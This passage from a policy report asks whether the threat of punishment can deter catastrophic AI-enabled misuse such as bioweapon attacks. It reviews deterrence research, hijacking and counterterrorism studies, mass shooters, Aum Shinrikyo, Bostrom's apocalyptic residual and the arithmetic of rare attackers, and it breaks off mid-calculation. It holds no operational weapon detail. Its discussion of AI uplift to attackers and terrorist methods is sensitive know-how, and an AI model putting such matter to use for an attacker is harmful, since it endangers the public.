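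The death penalty is at the other extreme, and is the only punishment that a country with life imprisonment could add for mass murder. Researchers have published many studies of its effect on American homicide rates. Some found that executions save many lives, some that they cause more murders, and some that they do neither. The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) concluded that none of this research helps determine which is true, and recommended that policymakers not rely on it.

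Its reasons apply to any proposal to make the most severe penalty harsher. The studies needed to compare execution with a long or lifelong prison sentence, not with no punishment, yet none of them accounted for the severity of each state's prison sentences. They also had to assume that potential murderers know the risk of execution, which even researchers struggle to define. States had executed only 15% of the people sentenced to death since 1976, appeals courts overturn many death sentences, and the findings depend on how researchers calculate the risk.

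The Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* reports that 88% of leading American criminologists did not believe the death penalty deters homicide. They may well be right, but the National Research Council warned that a lack of evidence does not support either side. A legislature that made AI-assisted mass murder a capital crime would be guessing about whether the penalty would deter it.

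### What offenders believe about the risk

Most of these studies compare crime with the actual penalty or number of police, not with what offenders believed about them. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a paper for a US defence project, explains that even being punished matters because it changes what people expect to happen next time. Surveys give some support to the idea that beliefs affect behavior, since people who think punishment is more certain report committing, or intending to commit, fewer crimes.

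Severity is also at a disadvantage because offenders know so little about penalties that a legislature can double a sentence without their noticing. A new patrol is much easier to notice. According to a summary from the National Institute of Justice, even a very harsh sentence is ineffective if people think they have little chance of being caught.

People who have committed crimes before tend to think the risk of being caught is lower than beginners do. Exploring the Problem Space (2022), a blog, quotes this finding from Nagin's 2013 review and its explanation that people who get away with a crime worry less about the next one. A person planning a single mass killing may have no such experience and might overestimate how likely the police are to catch them. That would help deterrence, but someone who has already obtained forbidden help from an AI system without consequences may start to feel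 safe.

An arrest raises a person's estimate of the risk of being caught, but perhaps not for long. *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating*, published in *Criminology* in August 2026, tested this using two long-running studies of young people. Those arrested recently thought arrest considerably more likely than they had before. Those arrested longer ago had changed their estimate only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. To use invented numbers, someone who thinks that 20% of crimes lead to arrest might say 35% just after being arrested and be back near 20% a year later.

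If being arrested deters a person only temporarily, news of someone else's arrest probably has a weaker effect. Nobody has tested this for AI misuse, but a single well-publicized prosecution seems unlikely to deter potential attackers for years. The authorities would have to keep catching offenders to maintain the effect, and a very rare crime has few offenders.

### Can these findings be applied to mass killing?

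The most recent broad review, *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime* (2025), in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science*, identifies 13 ways punishment can affect crime. Five reduce it and eight increase it, and the evidence for many of the 13 is mixed and inconclusive. In an earlier version, *How Punishment Affects Crime* (2024), van Rooij, Kuiper and Piquero say that the effects depend on the offender, the offence, the punishment and the jurisdiction.

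The evidence seems to show that longer sentences sometimes deter, but that the effect is usually small when sentences are already long and rarely justifies the cost. Kuiper goes further in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Harsher punishments, a safer society?*, where she says that years of research have found no evidence that harsher punishments reduce crime. That is too strong, because the Italian pardon and California's three-strikes law both provide such evidence.

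If the effects depend on the offender and the offence, it matters who was in these studies. The participants included people with unpaid fines, Californians with felony records, teenagers in Florida and probationers who used drugs. In the Italian sample, about 80% had committed drug or property offences and fewer than 1% had a university degree. Almost everyone in these studies could also expect to survive the crime and have years of freedom to lose.

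There are too few mass killers for researchers to repeat the studies with them. Helland and Tabarrok could detect a 20% fall in arrests because the people they studied were arrested often. Suppose there would be one catastrophic attack every ten years without a new law, and the law would prevent a fifth of them. There would then be one fewer attack every fifty years, which no one could distinguish from luck. By the time anyone had the data, AI and the law would both have changed many times.

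Evidence from ordinary offenders could also mislead in either direction. Drago and colleagues report that poor self-control is the leading explanation for the weak response among Florida's teenagers. An attacker who spends a year preparing has time to look up the law and think about prison, and may respond more to the threat of punishment than an eighteen-year-old who steals a car on impulse. A scientist with a career and a family would also lose a great deal from arrest alone. But the threat of arrest is a weak deterrent for someone whose friends would admire the attack, and no deterrent for someone who expects to die carrying it out.

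The finding that extra severity adds little deterrence when a sentence is already very long seems the safest to apply to AI misuse. It holds for several kinds of offender, and there is reason to expect it of anyone who cares less about the distant future than the near future. The finding about certainty is harder to apply, because most of the evidence for it concerns police officers whom offenders can see. Hijackers and terrorists have attacked often enough for researchers to test directly whether some threats deterred them, but very few of their attacks killed people on a catastrophic scale.

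## Has the threat of punishment reduced terrorism?

Governments have imprisoned and shot terrorists, bombed their bases and demolished their homes, but researchers have rarely measured whether attacks fell as a result. *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven that evaluated a policy with even moderate rigor. *Research on Terrorism and Countering Terrorism* (LaFree and Dugan, 2009) quotes a 1988 complaint that few areas of social science had produced so much writing "on the basis of so little research". Later reviews of criminal justice responses to terrorism still report large gaps in the evidence.

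The seven studies provide little evidence that punishment reduces terrorism. Heavier penalties for hijackers had no discernible effect, although Lum and colleagues warn that the research on this was very limited. Retaliation seemed to make things worse, since terrorist attacks increased in the short run after the United States bombed Libya in 1986 and after Israel attacked the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Airport metal detectors reduced hijackings, but they may have led some terrorists to switch to other kinds of attack.

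### Why American hijackings stopped

Hijacking is the most useful case because it was once common, the risk of capture changed quickly, and hijackers had very different motives. William Landes's 1978 paper, *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, examines why American hijackings surged and then almost stopped. There were eight from 1961 to 1967, 124 from 1968 to 1972, and 11 between 1973 and late 1976.

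Congress had made hijacking punishable by death in 1961, with a minimum sentence of 20 years, and it didn't change those penalties during the surge. But hijackers became less likely to get away. The authorities caught only 15% of the 1968 hijackers within a year, at a time when most hijackers wanted to reach Cuba. They caught 60% of the 1972 hijackers and all of those from 1973 onwards. Judges also gave harsher sentences, which averaged almost 30 years between 1972 and 1974.

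Landes compared the number of hijackings in each quarter with the proportion of hijackers caught, the proportion of those caught who went to prison, and the average recent sentence. Hijackings fell as each of these rose. He estimated that there would have been 55% to 63% fewer hijackings between 1968 and 1972 if the authorities had caught 80% of hijackers instead of 45%.

Landes tested some people's view that hijacking was a fad that would have ended anyway, using hijackings in other countries to measure the fad. American hijackings did rise and fall with foreign ones, but he calculated that halving foreign hijackings would have been associated with only 15% to 19% fewer in the United States. If a worldwide fad had produced the American result, the same pattern should also have appeared abroad, but American enforcement had no significant effect on foreign hijackings.

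Hijackers also seem to have learned from what happened to others. In November 1971 a man using the name D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in ransom money, and nobody found him. Seventeen more hijackers demanded a ransom and a parachute, and all failed. Three died, and the eleven who went to prison received sentences averaging 43 years. By the end of 1972 people had stopped trying, though a change to the aircraft's rear doors had also made the jump more dangerous.

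Even some mentally ill hijackers may have responded to the risk. Courts sent 15 of 60 captured hijackers to mental institutions before 1973, and 2 of 12 afterwards, when capture was certain. If certain capture had deterred only the sane, the proportion should have risen. Twelve people are too few to prove much, but the figures don't support the idea that mental illness makes potential attackers immune to threats.

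The evidence on sentences is the weakest part of the study. Landes had sentencing data for only 56 offenders, and judges became harsher at about the time that capture became more likely, so the two effects are hard to separate in so few years. His finding about the certainty of capture is more convincing, and it fits what criminologists have found for other crimes.

In January 1973, American airlines began searching all passengers and their hand luggage. Landes estimated that without these searches, and with capture no more likely than in 1972, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings by late 1976. He credited slightly more than half of the reduction to the searches and the rest to the higher risk of capture once a hijacking had begun. Hijackers risked arrest if they were searched, but they would also lose their weapons, so part of this success was deterrence by denial.

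### Did terrorists respond differently?

Most of the hijackers in Landes's study wanted a free flight or a ransom. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) asked whether hijackers with political or religious aims responded to the same measures. They collected data on 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide between 1931 and 2003, and analyzed the 826 from 1947 to 1985 for which they had good information. They classified 123 of these as terrorist.

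Researchers counted the days from each hijacking to the next attempt and tested whether the gaps grew longer after three policy changes. Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970. The United States ordered tighter screening of passengers and baggage in January 1972. In early 1973 it added metal detectors and police at checkpoints, and agreed with Cuba that each country would return hijackers or put them on trial.

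Dugan and colleagues treated Cuba's law as an increase in severity and the American measures as increases in the certainty of capture, but they acknowledge that Cuba's law could also count as an increase in certainty. Cuban law had no crime of hijacking before 1970, so the new law introduced a penalty instead of lengthening one.

Their estimates correspond to the following changes in the rate of new attempts. Only the three marked with an asterisk were statistically significant.

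| Policy | Hijackings to Cuba | All non-terrorist hijackings | Terrorist hijackings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba's law, 1970 | 34% lower* | 13% lower | 119% higher |
| Tighter screening, 1972 | 7% higher | 2% lower | 64% lower |
| Metal detectors, police and treaty, 1973 | 62% lower* | 63% lower* | 47% lower |

Dugan and colleagues conclude that these policies reduced ordinary hijackings but not terrorist ones. This is plausible, but their data can't establish it. The 1973 measures were associated with a 47% fall in terrorist hijackings, which narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance. With so few terrorist cases, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about three quarters to a small rise. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two groups is only weak evidence that terrorists respond less.

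In the hijacking research, ordinary hijackers responded strongly to the 1973 package of measures. Terrorists may have responded too, perhaps less strongly, so the research doesn't show that they ignore the risk of capture. Even for ordinary hijackers, we can't tell how much of the fall in hijackings came from fear of punishment, because the package combined the treaty with measures that kept weapons off planes.

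There is still good reason to expect terrorists to respond less to the threat of punishment than other hijackers. A hijacker who wants to reach Cuba fails if he is caught at the airport, but one who wants publicity may get it from the arrest. The Federal Aviation Administration, which supplied much of the data, counted a hijacking as successful only if the hijackers reached their destination without being killed or arrested on landing, so by its definition the hijackings of September 11, 2001 failed.

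### When punishment leads to more attacks

Punishing a terrorist can bring a movement new recruits, while punishing a burglar rarely persuades other people to take up burglary. Backlash is a rise in attacks caused by the punishment meant to reduce them. It can happen because people want revenge or because they stop seeing the government as legitimate. A threat can therefore deter some potential attackers and still increase total attacks, if it creates more attackers than it stops.

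*The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) estimated how the risk of new attacks changed after each of six prominent British measures against Irish republican violence between 1969 and 1992. The risk rose after three of the measures, which fits backlash, and fell after one, which fits deterrence. The other two had no apparent effect.

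The three measures that seemed to backfire were quite different, as LaFree and colleagues describe them. The government detained nearly 2,000 suspects under a policy called internment. It later began to treat jailed terrorists as ordinary criminals instead of political prisoners, and gave the local police more responsibility for security. In Gibraltar, British forces shot and killed three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The measure whose results fitted deterrence was Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops.

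Internment was likely to provoke a backlash because it swept up so many people. The backlash against the other two measures is more surprising, because Britain aimed them at convicted prisoners and IRA members. Punishing the right people may still provoke a backlash if their community objects to how the government treats them.

Operation Motorman's success resembles the effect of extra police on street crime. Thousands of soldiers on patrol make an attack harder to carry out and an arrest more likely, so the fall in attacks doesn't show that fear of prison was responsible. Six measures from one conflict, each introduced as events were changing quickly, also can't establish how often backlash occurs.

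Harsh measures do not always cause a backlash. *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, a 2012 study by Laura Dugan and the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, cites research finding that indiscriminate Russian violence in Chechnya reduced insurgent attacks by about 24% over three months. It also cites a study of the Iranian revolution, which found that repression reduced protests at first but increased them later. A government that judges a crackdown by its first few months may therefore miss a later backlash.

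Backlash seems less likely after the arrest of someone who tried to start a pandemic, because few communities would take that person's side. It becomes more likely if the police treat a whole religious or national group as suspects.

### Punishing the attacker's family

Prison can't punish a suicide bomber who dies in the attack, so Israel has tried to deter bombers by threatening to demolish their families' homes. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) studied this policy during the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. It matched the home districts of 150 suicide attackers with the places and dates of house demolitions.

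The Israeli army destroyed or sealed 628 houses as punishment because suicide attackers or other people accused of involvement in attacks had lived there. In 2004 and 2005 it also destroyed 1,172 houses because of their location, for example along the border between Gaza and Egypt, regardless of what their owners had done.

After a punitive demolition, about 6% fewer suicide attackers came from the same district in the following month. A typical increase in punitive demolitions, of about two houses, reduced the number of attackers by 11.7%. But a typical increase in demolitions unrelated to the owners' conduct raised the number by 48.7%. Curfews also seemed to increase attacks, while killing selected militants had no clear effect.

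Benmelech and colleagues studied Israel's demolitions of Palestinian houses and conclude that selective punishment deters suicide attacks, while indiscriminate punishment provokes them. This is the best evidence that a threat to relatives they care about can influence people who expect to die. But the deterrent effect faded after about a month, and demolitions in neighboring districts had no significant effect.

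That last result is strange if the demolitions worked by making a threat credible. Israel applied the policy in every district, so a demolition in one should have warned potential attackers in the next. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers may be short-sighted, or that the effect may come from the humiliation of walking past a ruined house. The 48.7% figure also needs some caution, because nearly all of the demolitions it is based on took place in Gaza, most of them in a single year.

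Demolishing houses would be hard to defend even if it worked reliably. The policy is selective only in that it targets families connected to an attack. About 4,070 people lived in the 628 houses, an average of more than six in each. Suppose a district produces one suicide attacker every two months. If each demolition reduces the next month's number by 6%, preventing one attacker takes roughly 33 demolitions, and more than 200 people lose their homes.

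Human rights organisations have told Israel's Supreme Court that the policy of demolitions is a war crime because it punishes innocent people for what others did. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying state from destroying property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. Israeli officials say the demolitions fall within this exception, and the court has repeatedly declined to interfere. A criminal law against AI misuse could not copy the policy without abandoning the principle that courts punish people only for their own acts.

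### Making it more attractive to stop

Becker's model implies that a government can discourage a crime by improving the alternatives as well as by punishing the crime. Dugan and Chenoweth (2012) tested both approaches in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*. They argue that terrorists care less about their own punishment than about their movement and the people it claims to represent. If so, the threat of prison may matter less to a terrorist than an improvement in those people's lives.

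Researchers used a computer program to find Israeli government actions in Reuters news reports from June 1987 to December 2004, and assistants checked the results. They rated each action on a seven-point scale, from full concessions to deadly force. They classed lifting a curfew as conciliatory, for example, and making arrests as repressive. They then compared the actions in each month with the number of Palestinian attacks the following month.

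Repression was never followed by a fall in attacks, and during the second intifada, more repression was followed by more attacks. Conciliation had better results, though over the whole period attacks tended to fall only after months with more than about eight conciliatory actions, and months with fewer may have been followed by a rise. During the second intifada, when suicide bombing was most common, attacks fell steadily as conciliatory actions increased.

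These correlations could be misleading. If the army learns that a group is planning attacks, it may carry out more raids just before them, and the raids will seem to have caused the attacks. Dugan and Chenoweth controlled for the number of attacks in the previous four months, but they had no measure of what the army expected.

News reports may also overstate a government's concessions relative to its repression. In *Rethinking Moving beyond Deterrence*, Alimi and Maney (2022) argue that this happens because governments publicize concessions and hide repression. They repeated part of the analysis for 1987 to 1992, using mainly declassified Israeli security records, and found no support for the claim that conciliation reduced attacks. However, their data end before the second intifada, the period when the original result was strongest.

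The finding that repression failed and the research on house demolitions could both be right, though they may seem to conflict. Dugan and Chenoweth combined threats, arrests, curfews and killings into a single count and looked at all kinds of attack. A measure that reduced only suicide bombing, and only for a month, could easily have no visible effect on those totals.

Conciliation works only on people who want something a government can give. A government can offer a nationalist movement more autonomy, but it has little to offer a person who wants revenge on all of society or who wants everyone to die. It may be able to help an isolated scientist with a grievance against an employer, if someone notices the grievance in time.

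### Threatening what terrorists value

Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins (2002) and Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva (2005) argued that threats to what terrorists value can deter them. The political scientist Alex Wilner has developed the same idea. A militant who is willing to die may still want to protect the group's leaders, territory, supporters or reputation, or the cause itself. A threat to the cause can even be stronger against someone who is willing to die for it.

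Some groups seem to have changed course because they feared losing support. Dugan and Chenoweth write that ASALA, an Armenian terrorist group, quickly reduced its attacks after losing the support of the Armenian diaspora. They also say that Palestinian groups turned away from attacks abroad because of popular anger at the killing of 11 Israeli athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics. Neither change required a government to carry out a threat. A group that depends on donations and recruits has its own reasons to avoid a massacre that would disgust its supporters.

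Israel's conflict with Hamas is a harder test of deliberate threats. Hamas won the 2006 Palestinian elections, ran charities and public services, and controlled territory in Gaza, so Israel could threaten almost everything on the list. A Hoover Institution article argues that Israel often deterred terrorist organisations and gained periods of relative quiet in Lebanon and the Palestinian territories. Kirchofer, in *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial*, likewise sees considerable but incomplete success against Fatah, the largest faction in the PLO, and later against Hamas. He attributes this success to denial, and notes that Israel never persuaded Palestinians to revolt against either organisation.

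But the quiet did not last. In *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023*, Lieberman (2025) lists earlier failures to deter Hamas in 2008–09, 2012, 2014 and 2021. He argues that repeated rounds of punishment, combined with strong defences, can trap the stronger side in a war of attrition that suits the weaker one.

Both views of the record can be correct because they measure success differently. A government that faces frequent rocket fire gains a lot from two quiet years, even if the rockets then return. But when a single attack could kill a million people, a threat that works for ten years and then fails once is a failure. The research on terrorism mostly shows whether a policy made attacks less frequent, and some attacks still happen even when the policy succeeds by that measure.

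Hamas is also close to the best case for this approach, since it had a lot to lose and everyone knew where it was. A government has far less to threaten when it faces a small cell with no territory or public following. A lone attacker may have only a family and a reputation. Threatening the family raises the same objections as demolishing its home, and an attacker who wants infamy gets it from the crime. The case for threatening what terrorists value is therefore weakest for lone attackers, whom AI could help most, and for apocalyptic groups that expect the world to end anyway.

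### Leaders, helpers and attackers

A mass-casualty attack by an organisation may need a leader to order it, someone to pay for it, technicians to make the weapon and someone to release it. None of the studies measured how each of these people responds to punishment, but they may respond differently because their motives differ.

Terrorist leaders have an organisation to protect, and the reaction to the Munich killings suggests that they notice when their supporters object. A threat to destroy the organisation could restrain them if they believe investigators would trace an attack to it. But Hamas's leaders attacked Israel despite repeated punishment, and a threat that deters most leaders could still fail to deter one.

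Financiers and technicians are probably easier to deter. Someone who sells equipment to the group for money resembles the hijackers who wanted a ransom, who gave up when capture became likely. A chemist who sympathizes with the cause may still not want to spend decades in prison for it. These people can also help the police. Dugan and Chenoweth describe how Italy offered leniency to members of the Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group, whose information led to other members' arrests. Spain pardoned imprisoned members of the Basque group ETA who publicly renounced it and its violence. A law that gives every participant the same life sentence, even those who leave or inform, would remove this incentive.

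The person who releases the weapon is the hardest to deter, especially if they expect to die. House demolitions are the only measure here with good evidence of an effect on such attackers, but that effect was brief and came from punishing their relatives.

The threat of prison may therefore stop more attacks by deterring helpers than by deterring attackers. Suppose a plot needs four helpers, and each has a 30% chance of backing out or going to the police. If they decide independently and nobody can replace them, the chance that all four continue is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If the plot needs only two helpers, the chance is 0.7², or 49%. Close friends in a committed group won't decide independently, so real plots may be harder to disrupt than this example suggests.

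Fahey's later analysis of 1,019 hijackings between 1948 and 2007 found that organisational resources distinguished the 122 terrorist hijackings from the rest. Organisations have money and skills, but also members who can lose their nerve. If AI can do a technician's work, the group has one fewer person whom the threat of prison might stop. If a lone attacker needs no helpers, this source of deterrence is gone.

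## How many attackers are beyond any threat, and does a small number matter?

When an attack needs only one person, it matters a great deal that some people would go ahead whatever the penalty. This undeterrable residual includes people who plan to die, members of groups that want the world to end, and people acting on delusions. They are a tiny fraction of humanity, but out of eight billion people that can still be a lot.

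### People who plan to die

The best evidence comes from American mass shooters, because researchers have recorded their lives in detail. *Trends and Recommendations* (Peterson and Densley, 2026) describes 202 people who carried out mass public shootings between 1966 and 2025. During the attack, 35.5% killed themselves and another 20% provoked the police into using lethal force. The threat of a life sentence does little to deter someone who plans to die in the attack.

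Other figures differ because they count different things. The National Institute of Justice reports, from an earlier version of the same database, that 30% of mass shooters were suicidal before the shooting and another 39% during it. Lankford and Silva (2025), in *The psychological and behavioral effects of social isolation on mass shooters*, counted only a history of suicidality unrelated to the attack and found it in 43 of 123 shooters (35%). Deterrence depends on whether the person intends to die in the attack. Someone who attempted suicide years ago but now hopes to escape may still dread prison.

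Terrorists seem to be suicidal less often than mass shooters. McBride, Haney and colleagues (2024) studied 320 people who carried out non-Islamist terrorist attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020. They found that 19.3% had a history of suicidality, intended to die in the attack, or killed themselves during or just after it, compared with 70% of mass shooters. But the difference disappeared among terrorists who killed four or more people, so the deadliest attackers may also be the hardest to deter.

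Many mass shooters also had little else to lose. Of the 56 whom Lankford and Silva classed as socially isolated, 75% were unemployed, 88% were single and 84% had no children. For people like them, arrest would bring few losses beyond the sentence itself. The isolated shooters killed 9.5 people on average, compared with 6.5 for the others.

Delusions explain far fewer attacks. Peterson and Densley say psychosis contributed directly to only a minority of mass shootings. *Examining differences between mass, multiple, and single-victim homicides to inform prevention*, which also covers killings within families, found that about 10% of mass homicides seemed to result directly from the killer's mental illness.

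A suicidal person whom no threat would stop this month may accept help, or fear prison again, by next year. Peterson and Densley think mass shootings often resemble suicide crises with violence directed outward, and that measures that prevent suicide can also prevent shootings. A biological attack that takes many months to prepare leaves time for the crisis to pass, but a shooting by someone who already owns a gun may not.

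### A cult that wanted to bring on the apocalypse

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the nonproliferation scholar Philipp Bleek describes how its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could help avert, then one that only they would survive, and finally one that they should hasten. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan. It spent millions of dollars on weapons, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in virology.

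The biological programme failed. Aum released two agents in a series of attacks, apparently without harming anyone. It had more success with the nerve gas sarin, which it used to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and to attack the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

Sources disagree about whether the subway attack killed 13 people or 14. Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks (March 20, 1995)*, gives 13. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025) reports that a fourteenth victim, who had suffered severe after-effects, died in 2020. Recent Japanese reports, such as Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026), count that person.

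Aum's leaders wanted the world to end, but they still worried about the police. In late 1990 police arrested three of them over a fraudulent land purchase. A senior member cited by Bleek said the cult thought a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological weapons facilities. It revived its biological programme in 1992. In early 1995 Asahara again expected a raid, but this time, according to the Ministry of Justice, he ordered the subway attack to prevent it.

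The fear of a raid had opposite effects in 1990 and 1995 because the cult's position had changed. In 1990 it had no working weapon, and getting rid of the evidence might have kept its leaders out of prison. By 1995 it had sarin. Its leaders had already ordered enough killings to face the death penalty, so holding back would not have saved them, which is the situation marginal deterrence is meant to prevent.

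Bleek also thinks that the cult grew bolder because it got away with its early crimes, and that a firm response to smaller offences might prevent larger ones. This is plausible, but it draws on one very unusual case. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018, 23 years after the subway attack.

### Who could cause a plague, and who would want to?

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggests why skilled people so rarely attempt mass murder. Someone able to release a plague today is probably a biologist with a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such people seldom want to kill strangers. The exceptions become famous, like Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years.

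Amodei worries that AI will give the biologist's ability to people who have much less to lose. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a million people have the skills to cause a plague, and one in ten million people with those skills would want to. The expected number of attackers is 0.1. If AI gives the same ability to a billion people, and one in a million of them would want to use it, the expected number rises to 1,000, even though nobody has become more violent.

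The new attackers would also be harder to deter. A penalty heavy enough to stop a biologist with a career might do little to stop someone isolated and suicidal.

Terrorist groups already have members with technical degrees, so education protects against terrorism less than Amodei's example of the biologist might suggest. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog examined the education of 335 terrorists and found that engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had been to university. An engineer can't necessarily grow a virus, but Amodei believes AI models without safeguards may soon be able to guide someone with a scientific or technical degree in a field other than biology through the whole process of producing a biological weapon.

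### Why terrorists have mostly failed with such weapons

Terrorists have tried to use chemical and biological weapons for decades and have killed few people with them. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the explosions killed the victims, not the gas. Its successor, the Islamic State, had about 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled more people than live in New York City, but it produced only weak mustard gas. Militants were caught with plans or material for the poison ricin in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025, but they never used it on anyone.

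Simple methods have worked better. In 2016 a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as died from the 2001 anthrax letters. On New Year's Day in 2025 a man with a truck killed 14 people in New Orleans, as many as Aum killed in the subway.

Terrorists tend to choose methods that are easy to obtain and likely to work, and this preference affects how they use AI. Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Nothing she found involved weapons of mass destruction.

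Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that many disturbed people may not want to use a biological weapon even if they could. The weapon might infect them, doesn't fit the military fantasies many of them have, and is hard to aim at particular victims. A project that takes months may also require more patience than they have. The Violence Project's *Mass Shooter Database* supports the point about patience. It records significant planning in only 31% of cases, though some shooters may have planned without leaving evidence.

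Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection". Ideological terrorists can be patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and even a very rare motive has to arise only once to lead to an attack. He would bet against an attack happening immediately after one becomes widely possible, but thinks the risk of a major attack is serious when added up over several years and millions of people.

The record of failure shows that these weapons have been difficult to make and use, but it is much weaker evidence of what terrorists will do if the weapons become easier to make and use. A group that prefers guns because they are reliable might change its mind if AI made a biological weapon reliable too. The record is also poor evidence that the threat of punishment has worked, because groups such as Aum and al-Qaeda tried to get these weapons.

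### How many people are in the residual?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Most people never would, but he expects that a few would destroy a city out of hatred, revenge or delusion, or just to see what happened. He calls people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". He argues that because of them, deterrence would be inadequate against a sufficiently destructive technology "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught".

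Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide. He argues that human characters and circumstances vary so much that some fraction of people would do almost anything. That is a good reason to think the group isn't empty, but we can't estimate the group's size from it, so his figure is a guess.

Mass shootings provide a rough check on Bostrom's figure of one in a million. Guns are easy to get in the United States, yet 202 people carried out mass public shootings there over six decades, fewer than one for every million Americans alive today. Many of them attacked a workplace or school they knew, and it is hard to believe that all of them would have destroyed a city. Bostrom's figure therefore looks too high, unless many people who would never shoot anyone face to face would be willing to kill from a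 distance. But even if it is a hundred times too high, about 80 potential attackers would remain worldwide.

The number of attackers whom no threat would deter can also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian governments and ideologies increase it. If so, mass surveillance meant to catch potential attackers could create more of them, as some British measures seem to have done in Northern Ireland. His main example is a character in a science fiction novel, so the size of this effect is unknown. He proposes deradicalization to reduce the number.

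Bostrom's argument depends on a weapon that may never exist. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen 2023) contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable. Nielsen takes both possibilities seriously and sees a range of positions between them. In a friendlier world, the residual would still exist, but most of its attacks would fail.

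### The arithmetic of rare attackers

Whether a small residual matters depends on how likely each attacker is to succeed. If N people attack and each has a probability q of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Suppose 1,000 people would attack if there were no penalty, each with a 5% chance of success. The table shows what happens as the threat of punishment deters more of them.

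| Share deterred | Attackers left | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 500 | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 100 | 5 | 99.4% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |

Deterring 99% of attackers would still leave a 40% chance of disaster here, although a law that deterred 99% of criminals would be exceptionally successful. Deterring the first 900 attackers barely changes the chance that at least one attack succeeds. Nearly all of the improvement comes from deterring the last hundred, who are presumably the hardest to deter.

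The result is different when attacks are rare and usually fail. Suppose there are ten potential attackers, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 1%. If the threat of prison deters five of them, that chance falls to about 0.5%, so halving the number of attackers roughly halves the risk.

The two cases differ in the expected number of successes, N × q. When this is well below one, deterrence reduces the risk roughly in proportion to the number of people deterred. Halving the number of attackers lowers the chance of at least one success from about 63% to 39% if the expected number starts at one, but only from about 99% to 92% if it starts at five.

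AI could move the world from one case to the other by raising q. If each of the 80 people in the smaller version of Bostrom's residual has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 8%. If each has a 5% chance, it is about 98%. Amodei says Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Doubling every attacker's chance of success would cancel out the effect of a law that deterred half of them.

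The table also assumes that the ten people whom nothing deters are as capable as the 990 who gave up. If the most skilled people have the most to lose, the ten who remain will be less capable. If each had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 10%, not 40%. Amodei fears that AI will remove this protection.

Deterrence can be valuable even when at least one attack is nearly certain to succeed. If each successful attack would kill a million people, cutting the expected number of successes from 50 to 25 would save 25 million lives on average. The last column of the table doesn't capture this benefit because one success counts the same there as fifty. That is appropriate if a single attack could end civilization, but most attacks that meet this report's definition of catastrophic misuse would be far smaller.

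Deterring some attackers also delays successful attacks. If these would otherwise happen once every two years on average, deterring half of the attackers would reduce that to once every four years. Governments could use the extra time to develop vaccines and other defences, but without those defences the risk would keep accumulating.

### What halving the residual would achieve

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would plausibly reduce the risk from an easy weapon of mass destruction by only 5% or 10%. He reasons from the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization, which he defines as killing at least 15% of the world's population or causing comparable economic damage. It might take hundreds if each attacker could destroy one city, but only one if that attacker could release a pathogen that spread across the world.

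Since nobody knows what kind of weapon might be invented, Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude, or factor of ten, as about equally likely. This is a uniform prior on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the number of attackers needed is somewhere between 1 and 1,000, a range of three orders of magnitude, and that the residual contains 1,000 people. Halving it to 500 prevents the catastrophe only if the number needed is between 500 and 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 500 to 1,000 is

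log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30

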